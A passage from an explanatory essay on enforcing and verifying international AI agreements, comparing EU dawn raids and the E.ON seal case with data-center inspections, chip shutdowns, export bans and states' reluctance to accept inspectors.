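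In less obvious cases, a broken seal might not justify the inference. If the Commission was wrong about E.ON, the mistake cost a rich company €38 million, whereas wrongly accusing a rival state of secretly training a dangerous model may collapse the agreement and start a race between the two states. The accused state would also object, as E.ON did, that the inspectors chose and applied the seal themselves, and there would be no court to settle the dispute. An agreement would therefore need to require several independent signs of tampering before imposing serious consequences.

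One way to keep the consequences proportionate is to direct them at the hardware. The draft treaty on artificial superintelligence does this by requiring chips to be shut down if inspectors cannot verify them. Nobody would have to prove a violation, and the owner could restart the chips after restoring verification. But the inspected state still has to turn them off, so the rule works better against a careless data center operator than against a determined government.

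Trade measures are the nearest thing to a fine, because they cost the state money and others can impose them without its consent. Members of an agreement could stop selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a state that refuses an inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an inspection agency and a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

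The chip ban would hurt some countries much more than others. A country that imports all its chips would be in trouble within a few years, whereas one that designs or makes them could withstand the ban or retaliate. Chips already installed would keep running. EU fines rise with a company's size, but this penalty would be weakest against the states most able to build a dangerous model.

### Whether states would open their data centers

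There is a good case that much of the EU model could work between states. Most of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared rely on inspectors being on site, and states have accepted intrusive inspections before. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests monitoring everything that enters and leaves a data center, an idea that draws on START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those two rivals accepted inspectors at the gates of weapons plants, so rival states could presumably accept them at data centers.

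Large data centers are also fairly hard to hide. Baker and colleagues would look for undeclared ones using satellite and infrared images, news reports and records from suppliers of specialised components. To find hidden rooms inside declared sites, they would check each site's design, as the IAEA does for nuclear facilities. An agreement could require seals and cameras at these sites from the start, so inspectors would not have to improvise on the first morning as they do in a raid. A treaty could also adopt, almost unchanged, the rule from the E.ON and EPH cases that inspectors need to prove tampering but not what the evidence contained.

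The first argument against inspections is that states have been reluctant to accept them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favours inspections but lists several obstacles. The Soviet Union's resistance to foreign inspectors made it harder for the Cold War powers to agree on limiting weapons. American drug makers, fearing for their trade secrets, campaigned in the 1990s against adding verification rules to the Biological Weapons Convention. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections came 13 years after the agency's founding, and AI developers could train many generations of models in that time.

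Secrecy is probably a bigger problem for AI inspections than it was for missile inspections, because someone with access to a data center's storage might leave with a copy of the model, while an inspector counting missiles could not take one. The paper therefore proposes starting with trial audits, covering only the largest clusters and designing inspections to protect trade secrets. This would give fewer companies and states a reason to object, but the largest clusters also hold the most valuable secrets.

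The two sides disagree less about technology than about what happens after a state refuses an inspection. Most people who doubt that states will accept inspections could still agree that a camera or a network tap would catch a good deal of cheating at a declared site. Optimists expect the other members to respond quickly and together, leaving the state worse off than if it had let inspectors in, while pessimists expect months of argument over an ambiguous seal as the suspected training run finishes. North Korea's case supports the pessimists, although it was already isolated and had less to lose from trade measures than a large AI power would.

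The disagreement is narrower for routine inspections, because they don't imply an accusation. The IAEA regularly visits declared nuclear sites. Chemical plants have had thousands of routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although no state has used its provision for challenge inspections. A state that had accepted permanent monitoring of its data centers would also find it awkward to end the monitoring suddenly, and doing so would warn other states. Surprise visits to places a government would rather not show depend more on police backing than any other part of the EU model.

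None of this can be tried without the main AI powers. In the autumn, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, acknowledged American opposition but promised to keep seeking an agreement, Uuk reports. After the US midterm elections weakened President Trump in November, the EU renewed its push through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter to EU leaders asks them to support it.
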